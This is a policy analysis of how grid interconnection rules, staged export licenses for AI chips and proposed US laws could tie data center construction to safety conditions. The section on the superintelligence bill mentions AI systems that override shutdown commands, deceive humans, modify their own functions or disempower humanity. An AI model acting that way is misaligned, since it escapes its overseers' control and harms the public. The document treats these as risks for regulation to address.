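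SPP has proposed another service, the Price Adaptive Load Service, for customers who can tolerate far more interruption. It would last one to ten years and be open only where the grid needs no new upgrades. SPP would cut these customers' power to zero whenever the local price of electricity rose above $25 per megawatt-hour, well below the triggers other operators have proposed. The service might suit a cryptocurrency mine, but it seems a poor fit for a data center full of expensive AI chips, whose owner loses far more than $25 for each megawatt-hour of computing it gives up.

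### The federal orders of June 2026

SPP and PJM made these proposals under pressure from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of six regional grid operators to show that its existing rules were adequate for large loads or propose changes. FERC wanted clearer procedures for applications and studies, protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades, and flexible service for loads that can reduce their power use. It also wanted rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant, and joint studies of such plants and loads. ERCOT received no such order because most of the Texas grid lies outside FERC's authority.

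All six operators had filed proposals by December. Holland & Knight finds common tools in them but no single national approach:

| Grid operator | Service for flexible or early customers | Upgrade costs and other terms |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | Interim service; firm or non-firm contract demand | Transmission owners expected to file cost rules separately |
| SPP | Conditional service for up to seven years; price-based service | Customer pays for upgrades above a cap |
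| New York | Firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal tiers | Security agreements and public summaries of upgrades |
| Midcontinent | Flexible service with a price trigger | Standard cost agreements, security and a public dashboard |
| California | Interim flexible connection | Local utilities stay in the lead |
| New England | Flexible service with a price trigger | Exit fee; firm customers must bring new power supply |

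Under SPP's cap, other customers in the region would contribute up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is lower, toward the upgrades for each connection point. Above 50 MW, the $25 million limit applies. If a 500 MW campus needed $100 million of upgrades, its owner would be responsible for $75 million, over as long as 40 years. The owner would also have to post security, which would shrink as the equipment aged. This puts much more money at stake than the Texas deposits do, and ties the amount to the cost of the upgrades the campus requires.

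PJM's filing proposes something close to a gate on expansion. PJM would record the demand of existing large sites in a registry and require a study of any increase above that baseline. If FERC accepts this, a campus in the region could not draw more power from the grid than PJM had assessed without another study. PJM would also study new power plants and new large loads together in a 12-month cycle.

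These are still proposals, and FERC has not accepted everything put before it. In October it approved a PJM registry of large customers but rejected PJM's plan to make big new users arrange extra power or be the first to lose supply in an emergency. FERC held that states decide which customers to cut off first, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centers without critical functions should lose power first, but he wanted state regulators to write that rule.

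The decision probably leaves more room for interim service, because customers who choose it agree to interruptions in exchange for an earlier start. The decision does limit what a grid operator can impose on customers who have not agreed to interruptions. PJM has asked for several of its latest changes to take effect on March 16, 2027.

### Ireland's condition on where the power comes from

Ireland has gone further than most American regions in making data centers supply their own capacity. Data centers already use more than a fifth of the country's electricity, and for several years the grid operator accepted hardly any new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, replaced that near-freeze with conditions. A new data center must provide on-site or nearby generation or storage that matches the grid capacity it requests and takes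 part in the electricity market. After a phase-in of about six years, it must also match 80% of its annual consumption with additional renewable generation in Ireland.

The Texas rules mostly test whether a customer is serious, while the Irish rules mostly test whether the country can supply the customer without running short of power or missing its climate targets. The closest American equivalent to the Irish rules is New England's proposal, under which firm customers would bring new supply.

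Of the two Irish conditions, the generator requirement is much easier to enforce. An engineer can check that the generator exists and works before the data center is switched on, so permission to switch on can depend on it. The renewable requirement takes full effect only after the data center has been running for years. If the promised wind farms are late, the regulator will have to penalize an operating business or give it more time, and giving it more time is much easier.

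### Do deposits clear out speculative requests?

The best-known evidence comes from AEP Ohio, a utility that serves the fast-growing data center market around Columbus. It stopped taking on new data centers there in 2023 because it lacked transmission capacity. By the time Ohio's regulators approved a special tariff in July 2025, developers had asked it for about 30 GW. Within months, after developers had to confirm their interest on the new terms, the company's count fell by more than half, to about 13 GW.

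This is good evidence that many requests were not firm, but weaker evidence for deposits specifically. The Ohio tariff relies mainly on a minimum bill. New data centers above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they sign up for, whether or not they use it, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period. They must also prove they are financially sound and pay an exit fee if they cancel. A developer that signed up for 500 MW and used 250 MW would pay for 425 MW after its ramp-up. At an illustrative charge of $5 per kilowatt per month, the 175 MW gap would cost it $10.5 million a year, more than the $8 million it would have forfeited in total under the Texas draft.

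The drop also doesn't show which projects left. Some were surely duplicates or speculative. Others may have been sound projects whose developers found better terms in another state, or projects from small firms that could not satisfy the utility about their finances. Separating these groups would require tracking how much of the missing 17 GW was built elsewhere. The remaining 13 GW is still a very large amount for one utility, so the tariff may have left many speculative projects in place.

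Deposits alone might not deter developers from filing requests for campuses they don't intend to build. Suppose a developer filed ten requests in Texas for 500 MW each, intending to build only one campus. Under the March draft, if it withdrew the other nine requests before signing connection agreements, it would forfeit 80% of $25 million on each, or $180 million in all, leaving aside the utilities' costs. The campus it did build would cost about $9.6 billion without its computers, so the forfeits would add less than 2% to the price. The developer might well accept that if ten places in the queue got it power a year sooner. Under the final rule, the ten requests would cost it $1 million in study fees plus whatever the utilities had spent, assuming that withdrawals are treated the same way as unused capacity.

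A deposit of this size would mostly discourage applicants who have land but no financing. That is still useful, since they may account for a large part of the queue. The duty to disclose duplicate requests could do more to deter wealthy developers from submitting them, provided that utilities and ERCOT compare disclosures from different applicants.

It is hard to judge Senate Bill 6 by the Texas queue, which more than doubled between October 2025 and August 2026, when the law was in force but the commission had not yet adopted the interconnection rule. Developers may have ignored the coming rule or hurried to file ahead of it. ERCOT's audit of whether the projects in the queue are real should be more informative. By November 5 ERCOT had responses from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, and it planned to report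 its full findings on December 10.

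## How can chip deliveries be released in stages?

A campus can't do AI work until its chips arrive, even if its grid connection is finished. At Abilene, the buyer and the supplier settled the delivery dates between themselves. For a campus abroad, the US government can hold back the chips, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. US export rules apply to those chips even when they are made in Taiwan. The Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system.

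### How an export license works

The license applicant is the exporter, usually the chip designer, the company that assembles the servers, or a cloud company equipping its own site abroad. The application gives the type, number, value and intended use of the items, and names the *ultimate consignee*, who receives the goods abroad, and the *end users*. BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, mainly about whether the recipient might pass the chips on or put them to military use. Licenses for Microsoft's and OpenAI's data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used to take months, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

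A license covers a fixed quantity of chips and normally lasts four years. An exporter that has shipped the full quantity needs a new license to ship more. Because the license names the recipient and the end users, the recipient can't transfer the chips to another company without further permission, even in the same country. BIS can tie the license to one site and require security measures, regular reports or inspections. It can also suspend or revoke the license before the exporter has shipped the full quantity.

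BIS can stage chip deliveries to a large campus by granting several small licenses instead of one large one, and reviewing how the recipient handled each delivery before allowing the next. Holding back chips wastes less than stopping most other parts of a project, because the supplier can sell undelivered chips to someone else, while an unused substation can't be moved. The campus owner still has to pay for the empty hall.

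A license sets only the maximum number of chips that can be delivered, so actual deliveries can be much lower. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). By May 11, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

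### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE project is the clearest case of a very large campus that depended on American export decisions. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW campus that starts with a 1 GW data center. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building that first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners (G42, 2025). At full size, the campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country currently does, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

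| Date | Event | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | The two presidents attend the unveiling | 5 GW planned, 1 GW first |
| November 2025 | Commerce approves chips for G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s |
| May 2026 | The UAE's ambassador announces the first delivery | Not published |
| July 2026 | BIS lets named recipients import chips without a license | No limit |
| October 2026 | First phase nearly finished | 200 MW |

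Reuters reported in May 2025 that the U.S. and UAE governments were discussing up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. Six months later, G42 received approval for about a third of its yearly share under the terms discussed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced this approval and one for an equal amount for Humain, a Saudi company.

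G42's approval for this first tranche might have filled about half of the campus's first 200 MW phase or all of it, depending on whether "GB300" means one chip or a module of two. At roughly 2 kW for each chip and its share of the server, 35,000 chips would draw 70 MW of IT power. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that carries two of these chips, and 35,000 modules would draw 140 MW. If cooling adds as much as it does at Abilene, total facility power would be 105 MW or 210 MW. Commerce wrote of "chips", which suggests the lower figure, but a quantity limit needs a better-defined unit than a product name.

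Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It promised to monitor compliance continuously. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) mentions a "Regulated Technology Environment" and safeguards under joint US and Emirati oversight, but gives no test that an outsider could apply.

The UAE's access to chips is also linked to its renewed commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), an article by the law firm Crowell & Moring. This kind of condition is fairly easy to check if the two sides agree on what counts as an investment and when it must be made. The BIS rule of July 2026 includes no schedule for releasing a given number of chips for a given sum invested.

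### From a limit on chips to a list of names

The July rule replaced the staged licenses with a list of approved recipients. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips still need a license to enter the UAE unless the ultimate consignee and every end user are on the list. The list includes UAE government agencies, but state-owned companies are not covered automatically. It also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

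G42 and its cloud business, Core42, are on the list for 270 days. Their approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" by then or apply for approval. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days from receiving an application to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Secretary is meant to consider the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record.

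This expiry date is the only real gate left in the arrangement, and it has two gaps. The rule sets no maximum quantity, so G42 can import as many chips as suppliers will sell it before April. The rule also sets no expiry date for the American companies, so if G42's approval lapsed, Oracle or OpenAI could probably still bring chips to the same campus, as long as G42 was neither the consignee nor an end user.

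The rule doesn't fix the site either. It leaves the address column blank for both G42 and Core42 and describes the column as an aid to identifying the companies. In September 2026, the UAE was replacing its single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Iranian drones had earlier struck Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran had named the new campus as a target. The July rule lets G42 move its deliveries without asking BIS, whereas a license tied to one address would have needed an amendment for each new site, giving BIS an occasion to review security there.

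BIS also dropped the quantity limit before it could have learned much from the first tranche. The ambassador announced the first delivery on May 8, and the new rule took effect on July 10, so G42's new chips had been in the country for about two months. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the 200 MW phase in October as almost finished, so its chips had probably not yet run at full scale. BIS may have relied on what it knew from earlier exports to the UAE, where it keeps an export control officer. But its published reasons were mainly the military partnership, including the UAE's help in a recent US campaign in the region, and the country's progress on export controls, with no results from the campus among them.

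### A schedule that nobody used

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have released chips to most of the world on a fixed schedule. It placed few limits on the United States and 18 close allies and largely kept chips from China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. The UAE was in a large middle group, where a buyer's limit depended on its legal status and security.

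The rule measured chips by *total processing performance* (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so a limit of 790 million TPP equals about 50,000 H100s, or a smaller number of faster chips. Measuring TPP avoids the confusion over what counts as one GB300.

| Route for a country in the middle group | Limit, in H100s |
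|---|---|
| Small orders, with no license | About 1,700 per buyer per year |
| Ordinary licenses | About 50,000 per country through 2027 |
| Approved national company | About 320,000 per country, reached in steps by 2027 |
| Approved global company from the US or a close ally | 7% of its worldwide total in any one country, and 25% across the middle group |

An approved company had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report regularly on its chips. An approved American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could place up to 70,000 in the UAE and up to 250,000 in the middle group as a whole. These limits rose in proportion to its worldwide total, and it did not need to submit a new application for each shipment.

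These limits would have been tight for the Abu Dhabi campus. With chips like those at Abilene, a 1 GW data center with about 670 MW of IT power would hold the equivalent of roughly 825,000 H100s. G42, as an approved national company, could have filled less than two-fifths of it. An American company filling it alone would have needed almost 12 million H100-equivalents worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. Several American companies could have shared the site, each within its own allowance, but a 5 GW campus would have been very difficult to fill at the time.

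The limits rose with time or with the company's own growth elsewhere. A buyer that kept to the security standards did not have to show what it had done with its earlier chips. A developer could therefore work out years ahead how many chips it might install. But this also meant that the government chose the numbers in January 2025, before it knew how fast chips or AI models would improve.

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The Trump administration considered the rule too burdensome for American companies and insulting to the countries in the middle group. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026. Nobody therefore knows whether companies would have met the security standards or whether BIS could have checked their reports.

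Under both the Diffusion Rule and the July 2026 rule, access to chips depends largely on who the recipient is. The Diffusion Rule also capped what an approved company could receive, but there is no cap for companies on the UAE list.

### What the rules cover at the end of 2026

BIS regulated physical shipments, so for years a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS guidance in May 2026 confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a license wherever it receives the chips (Mondaq, 2026), but the rules on renting were less clear.

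An interim rule released on November 16, 2026, deals with rented computing directly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule requires a license for chips going to any data center, anywhere, that the exporter knows will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, or less than 1% of one building at Abilene. The limit applies across linked data centers that share computing resources or workloads, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work between them.

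The rule also applies to chips already in place. If a foreign data center starts to provide the restricted access after delivery, its owner or operator must get authorization from BIS. Operators that already provide this access have 90 days to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is much more like a continuing condition than an ordinary quantity limit, because a change of customer can trigger a new decision years after delivery.

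The rule may not survive a legal challenge, however. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also urged Congress to pass a bill extending its authority to remote access. A data center company could argue that BIS would not have asked for that authority if it already had it. BIS maintains that the rule extends existing controls, and even that those controls have covered such rentals since 2023.

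The same rule requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. This exemption is a looser counterpart to BIS's list of trusted recipients for the UAE.

Congress may go further. Lawmakers from both parties want to attach chip controls to the annual defense bill, and House leaders of both parties support adding some, according to Lau and colleagues. One candidate, the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, along with remote access to them. Another, the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. A separate bill for a federal moratorium on data centers also has a clause on chip exports.

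### How a location check works

One method checks roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that it alone holds and sends back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have covered at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. Network delays can make the chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if the signal travels faster than it would in fiber, for example over a radio link.

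With a server in Abu Dhabi, this method can show that a chip is not in China, but not which building it is in. That would take inspectors or security cameras. The method also fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a device near the server could then answer in the chip's place. A chip that goes offline and stops answering may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or in storage, so the authority has to decide in advance how long an owner can leave a chip unaccounted for.

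Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This could start sooner than checks required by a new law, but Nvidia would be checking its own customers. It has a reason to be lenient with a large buyer, but a stronger reason to be strict if failures put its export licenses at risk. A location check shows where a chip is but doesn't disable it, whereas some proposals call for chips that stop working unless their license is renewed.

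### Contracts that pay by the gigawatt

Companies have also used staged chip deliveries for commercial reasons. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. That averages $10 billion per gigawatt, about a quarter of the cost of a gigawatt of IT power at Abilene, based on Epoch AI's estimates.

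The letter was not a binding contract, and the two companies abandoned its stages within half a year, although both wanted the deal. In February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI in an ordinary funding round, without deployment milestones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the next month that Nvidia was unlikely to invest the full $100 billion.

AMD's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI has firmer terms. OpenAI is to deploy 6 GW of AMD chips, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The first part becomes available with the first gigawatt and the rest in steps as purchases approach 6 GW. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last at $600. At that price, the whole warrant would be worth $96 billion.

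These milestones are a good way to share commercial risk. AMD gives away its shares only as OpenAI buys the chips, and it can check the purchases against its own sales records. But missing a milestone does not stop anyone from building, because OpenAI would forgo some shares and could still buy chips from someone else. Both companies also gain when the next gigawatt arrives, so neither has a reason to delay it over a risk to the public. The contracts are useful to regulators mainly as a model of how to define precisely what triggers each payment.

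The unit used in the schedule also matters. If a new generation of chips does twice as much computing per watt, a schedule in gigawatts allows computing power to double without any new decision. A schedule in TPP would allow only half as many gigawatts of the new chips. A grid operator would prefer a limit in gigawatts, while an authority worried about what the largest AI models can do would prefer TPP, which tracks computing power more closely.

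### What a chip milestone can establish

Quantity is the easiest thing to verify. Suppose BIS licensed 100,000 chips in four tranches of 25,000 and would not release the second until inspectors had accounted for the first. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 250 chips, or 1% of the tranche, were missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 25 were missing, the chance would be about 26%. Sampling is therefore likely to catch diversion large enough to equip another data center, but it could easily miss the theft of a few servers.

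The chips' location is harder to confirm, but inspections and location checks together can establish it well enough for most purposes. Ownership is harder still to establish because the company named on the license may be acting for another. Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer while facing allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until November 2026. Under the November rule, exporters should treat a data center's refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. They should also keep records of the data center's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers, but these records can still be false or out of date.

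A chip delivery milestone can't establish what the chips are used for. A company can train a new model on a rack of Nvidia servers one week and use the same rack to answer customers' questions the next, as the first buildings at Abilene show. The chips, their owner and their location stay the same. The November rule makes one distinction by use, exempting commercial recommender systems (software that suggests products or videos) from its license requirement. Applying the exemption requires knowing what the customer is running, which neither shipping records nor location checks can reveal.

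The operator's records can show which customer used how many chips and for how long. A job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks is probably a large training run. BIS could require these records before releasing the next tranche, although customers would object to sharing them with a foreign government. Even complete records would show only the size of the training run. Someone would have to test the resulting model to find out whether it could help a person attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

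## Can permission to build depend on AI safety evaluations?

For about six months in 2025, US policy was to include terms about AI models in the leases for data center sites. Executive Order 14141, which President Biden signed on January 14, in his last week in office, aimed to put large AI data centers on land belonging to the Departments of Defense and Energy. As a landlord, the government can set terms that a planning office can't, because a company that wants to rent federal land has to accept them or build elsewhere.

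### Leases with an evaluation clause

The timetable in the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) was very fast for projects of this size:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Each department identifies at least three sites, if possible |
| March 31, 2025 | The departments invite proposals, with up to 30 days to reply |
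| June 30, 2025 | They announce any winners and set out the lease terms |
| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to have issued every permit needed for construction |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for starting construction |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for running at full capacity |

The order covered any "frontier AI data center", meaning one that could be used to develop a model about as good as the best of its day. This definition doesn't go out of date, as a limit set at a fixed number of chips would. But to apply it to a building plan, an official has to guess how good the best models will be when the data center opens.

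Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do on the site and the security measures they would take. The departments would weigh those measures and each applicant's ability to carry them out, along with its finances and its record in construction.

The lease would then require the company to follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security. These standards had to protect *model weights*, the numbers that determine a model's outputs. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it.

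The company would also have to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations". The evaluations would cover national security risks and other significant risks from any model the company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site.

The order set no date for a safety test, no standard for passing and no consequence for a bad result. A company that signed the memorandum and cooperated would have met the condition whatever the tests found. The clause on electricity was stricter. By the time the data center was operating, the company had to have bought enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour. The order could therefore have kept a finished site closed for lack of clean power, but not because a model was dangerous.

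President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, about three weeks after the departments were due to announce winners. Construction was not due to start for another five months, so the order produced no results, though some of its wording is useful. The order that replaced it, which Astrid has republished, directs the Secretary of Commerce to offer qualifying projects financial support such as loans, grants and tax incentives. It has no clause on model evaluation. Agencies could still negotiate one into a lease, but they no longer have a general instruction to do so.

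The federal government has since continued to test models, but separately from its decisions about federal land. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The process is voluntary, so no permit or lease depends on it.

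### A halt on construction until Congress acts

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), or S. 4214, would link building to safety much more bluntly. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed the bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, introduced it in March. It would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data center until Congress has passed a list of other laws.

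Under the bill, a site counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its computers do, if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it is equipped either to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or to cool individual components with liquid. One building at Abilene draws about five times the 20 MW threshold.

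The physical tests are sensible because a site plan doesn't show what the computers will do. An inspector can check a power rating or a cooling system without knowing anything about the software. But the same tests would also cover a large weather-forecasting supercomputer or a liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine. The bill counts connected sites under common control as one, so a developer could not avoid the tests by dividing a campus into 19 MW pieces.

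Under the bill, construction may not "commence or proceed", with no exception for projects already under way. If it had become law in mid-September 2026, it would have stopped work on the last two buildings at Abilene and left the other six running. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so replacing old chips with faster ones might count as an upgrade.

To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws ensuring that:

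- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe and effective
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, with policies in place to prevent job losses
- new data centers don't raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment
- affected communities can approve or reject a data center
- new data centers get no public subsidies and create union jobs

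One of those laws must also expressly end the moratorium.

No developer could meet these conditions on its own, so passing safety tests would not let a company build sooner. Several of the conditions are also hard to check, since it isn't clear how anyone would establish that a law "ensures" that workers share the gains. The clause requiring an express ending avoids some of that trouble, because builders would know when they could start again. It also makes the list largely a statement of intent, because one Congress can't bind the next, and a later one could lift the moratorium without passing anything on the list.

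The condition on product review, however, suggests a way around the timing problem. The bill would make construction wait for a testing system to exist, not for any particular model to pass. Congress could in principle set up such a system before the next campus breaks ground, even though nobody could yet test the models that the campus will train. But once the system was in place, companies could keep adding data centers even if it rejected one model after another.

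The bill would require the Secretary of Energy to report every quarter on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and jobs. The reports wouldn't have to include which models a site trains or how much computing those models take. The required list is a minimum, so the Secretary could add such items.

The bill's export section would go further than any current chip rule by banning sales of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover everything from product review to union labor. The United States itself would not have them on the day the ban began, and probably no other country would have all of them. The ban would therefore stop deliveries to the campus in Abu Dhabi and to close allies.

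### A halt on development until there are rules

In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a second bill, which would apply directly to AI systems and not to data center builders. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the development of advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

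After the pause, a company would have to submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The agency would also monitor the most advanced systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as overriding a command to shut down. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

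A company could keep building data centers during the pause, but it would be taking a large risk. If the pause lasted two years, a campus planned for training new models would have to be used for something else, such as running existing models for customers. The effect on construction would depend on how long investors expected the pause to last, and the sponsors' summary gives no end date.

Deciding which systems the bill covers is the harder problem. The summary doesn't specify how much computing power makes a system "advanced". It defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity would also count.

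Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Taken literally, the ban on deception would cover almost any model that can write a convincing lie when asked. The agency would have to narrow it to something like deceiving the developer without instruction, and then decide how much of that to allow.

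Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not stop its own developers without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

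### What the elections changed

Both bills have better prospects since the November 2026 elections, but neither looks likely to pass soon. In September, the Los Angeles Times said the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats have since won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Both bills expire with the outgoing Congress in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Each bill would then normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump has resisted calls for more federal oversight of AI, and if he vetoed a bill, Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and up to 290 in the House to override him.

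The moratorium bill hadn't moved beyond committee in either chamber. The House version, H.R. 9442, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee in June, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the new Congress to work on data centers and on the safety of AI models, but treats these as separate subjects. None of the data center bills it singles out makes construction depend on how an AI model performs in a test. The bills deal with disclosure of energy and water use, federal permitting, and who pays for power. One would make tax benefits depend on efficiency standards. Another, which the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance on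 November 9, would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers.

### Conditions on the use of computing power

Most other proposals set conditions on what companies do inside data centers rather than on construction. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licenses for deploying the most advanced models, and possibly for developing them. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has set out four options for pacing AI that also apply to how compute is used.

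OpenAI said in September 2026 that safety cases should precede further frontier training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because the developer has no finished model to test before a training run, it would have to argue from earlier models, smaller versions of the new one, and the security and monitoring it has in place. It would also need to explain what it will do if the model turns out more capable than expected.

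The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, uses a fixed amount of computing to define which training runs it covers. It would have the Department of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days, with standardized and classified tests, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* reports that developers of systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part, and that breaches would bring fines of at least $1 million a day.

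A building only loosely limits what a company can train, as the time needed to reach that threshold shows. Suppose that the chips at Abilene do useful work at 40% of their rated speed, or 800 trillion operations a second for each H100-equivalent. The first building, with 127,000 H100-equivalents, would take about 11 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The finished campus would take about 34 hours, so it could complete more than 200 such runs in a year. Permission for the campus covers all of these runs, though each could produce a model with different abilities.

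Other bills would let models run until an official intervenes. According to Crowell & Moring, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". It would also require independent audits. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would require the company to have the technical means ready.

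| Proposal | What it would stop | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (revoked) | Nothing on the strength of a test result | Nobody; Commerce only tests | Site runs |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Construction and upgrades | Congress | Construction stays halted |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development, later any unapproved release | New department | Model stays unreleased |
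| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use | Secretary of Commerce | Model runs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model already in operation | Homeland Security | Model runs |

The last column may matter most in practice, because evidence about a new model will often be inconclusive. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to find an imminent risk before it could act, so inconclusive evidence would favor the developer. Under the superintelligence bill, the same evidence would keep the model off the market, because the developer would have to obtain approval.

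### The site comes years before the model

At Abilene, contractors started work on the first substation more than three years before the first AI building opened, and six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Executive Order 14141 set a hurried schedule, but applicants would still have described their training plans by the end of April 2025, 32 months before the target for full operation.

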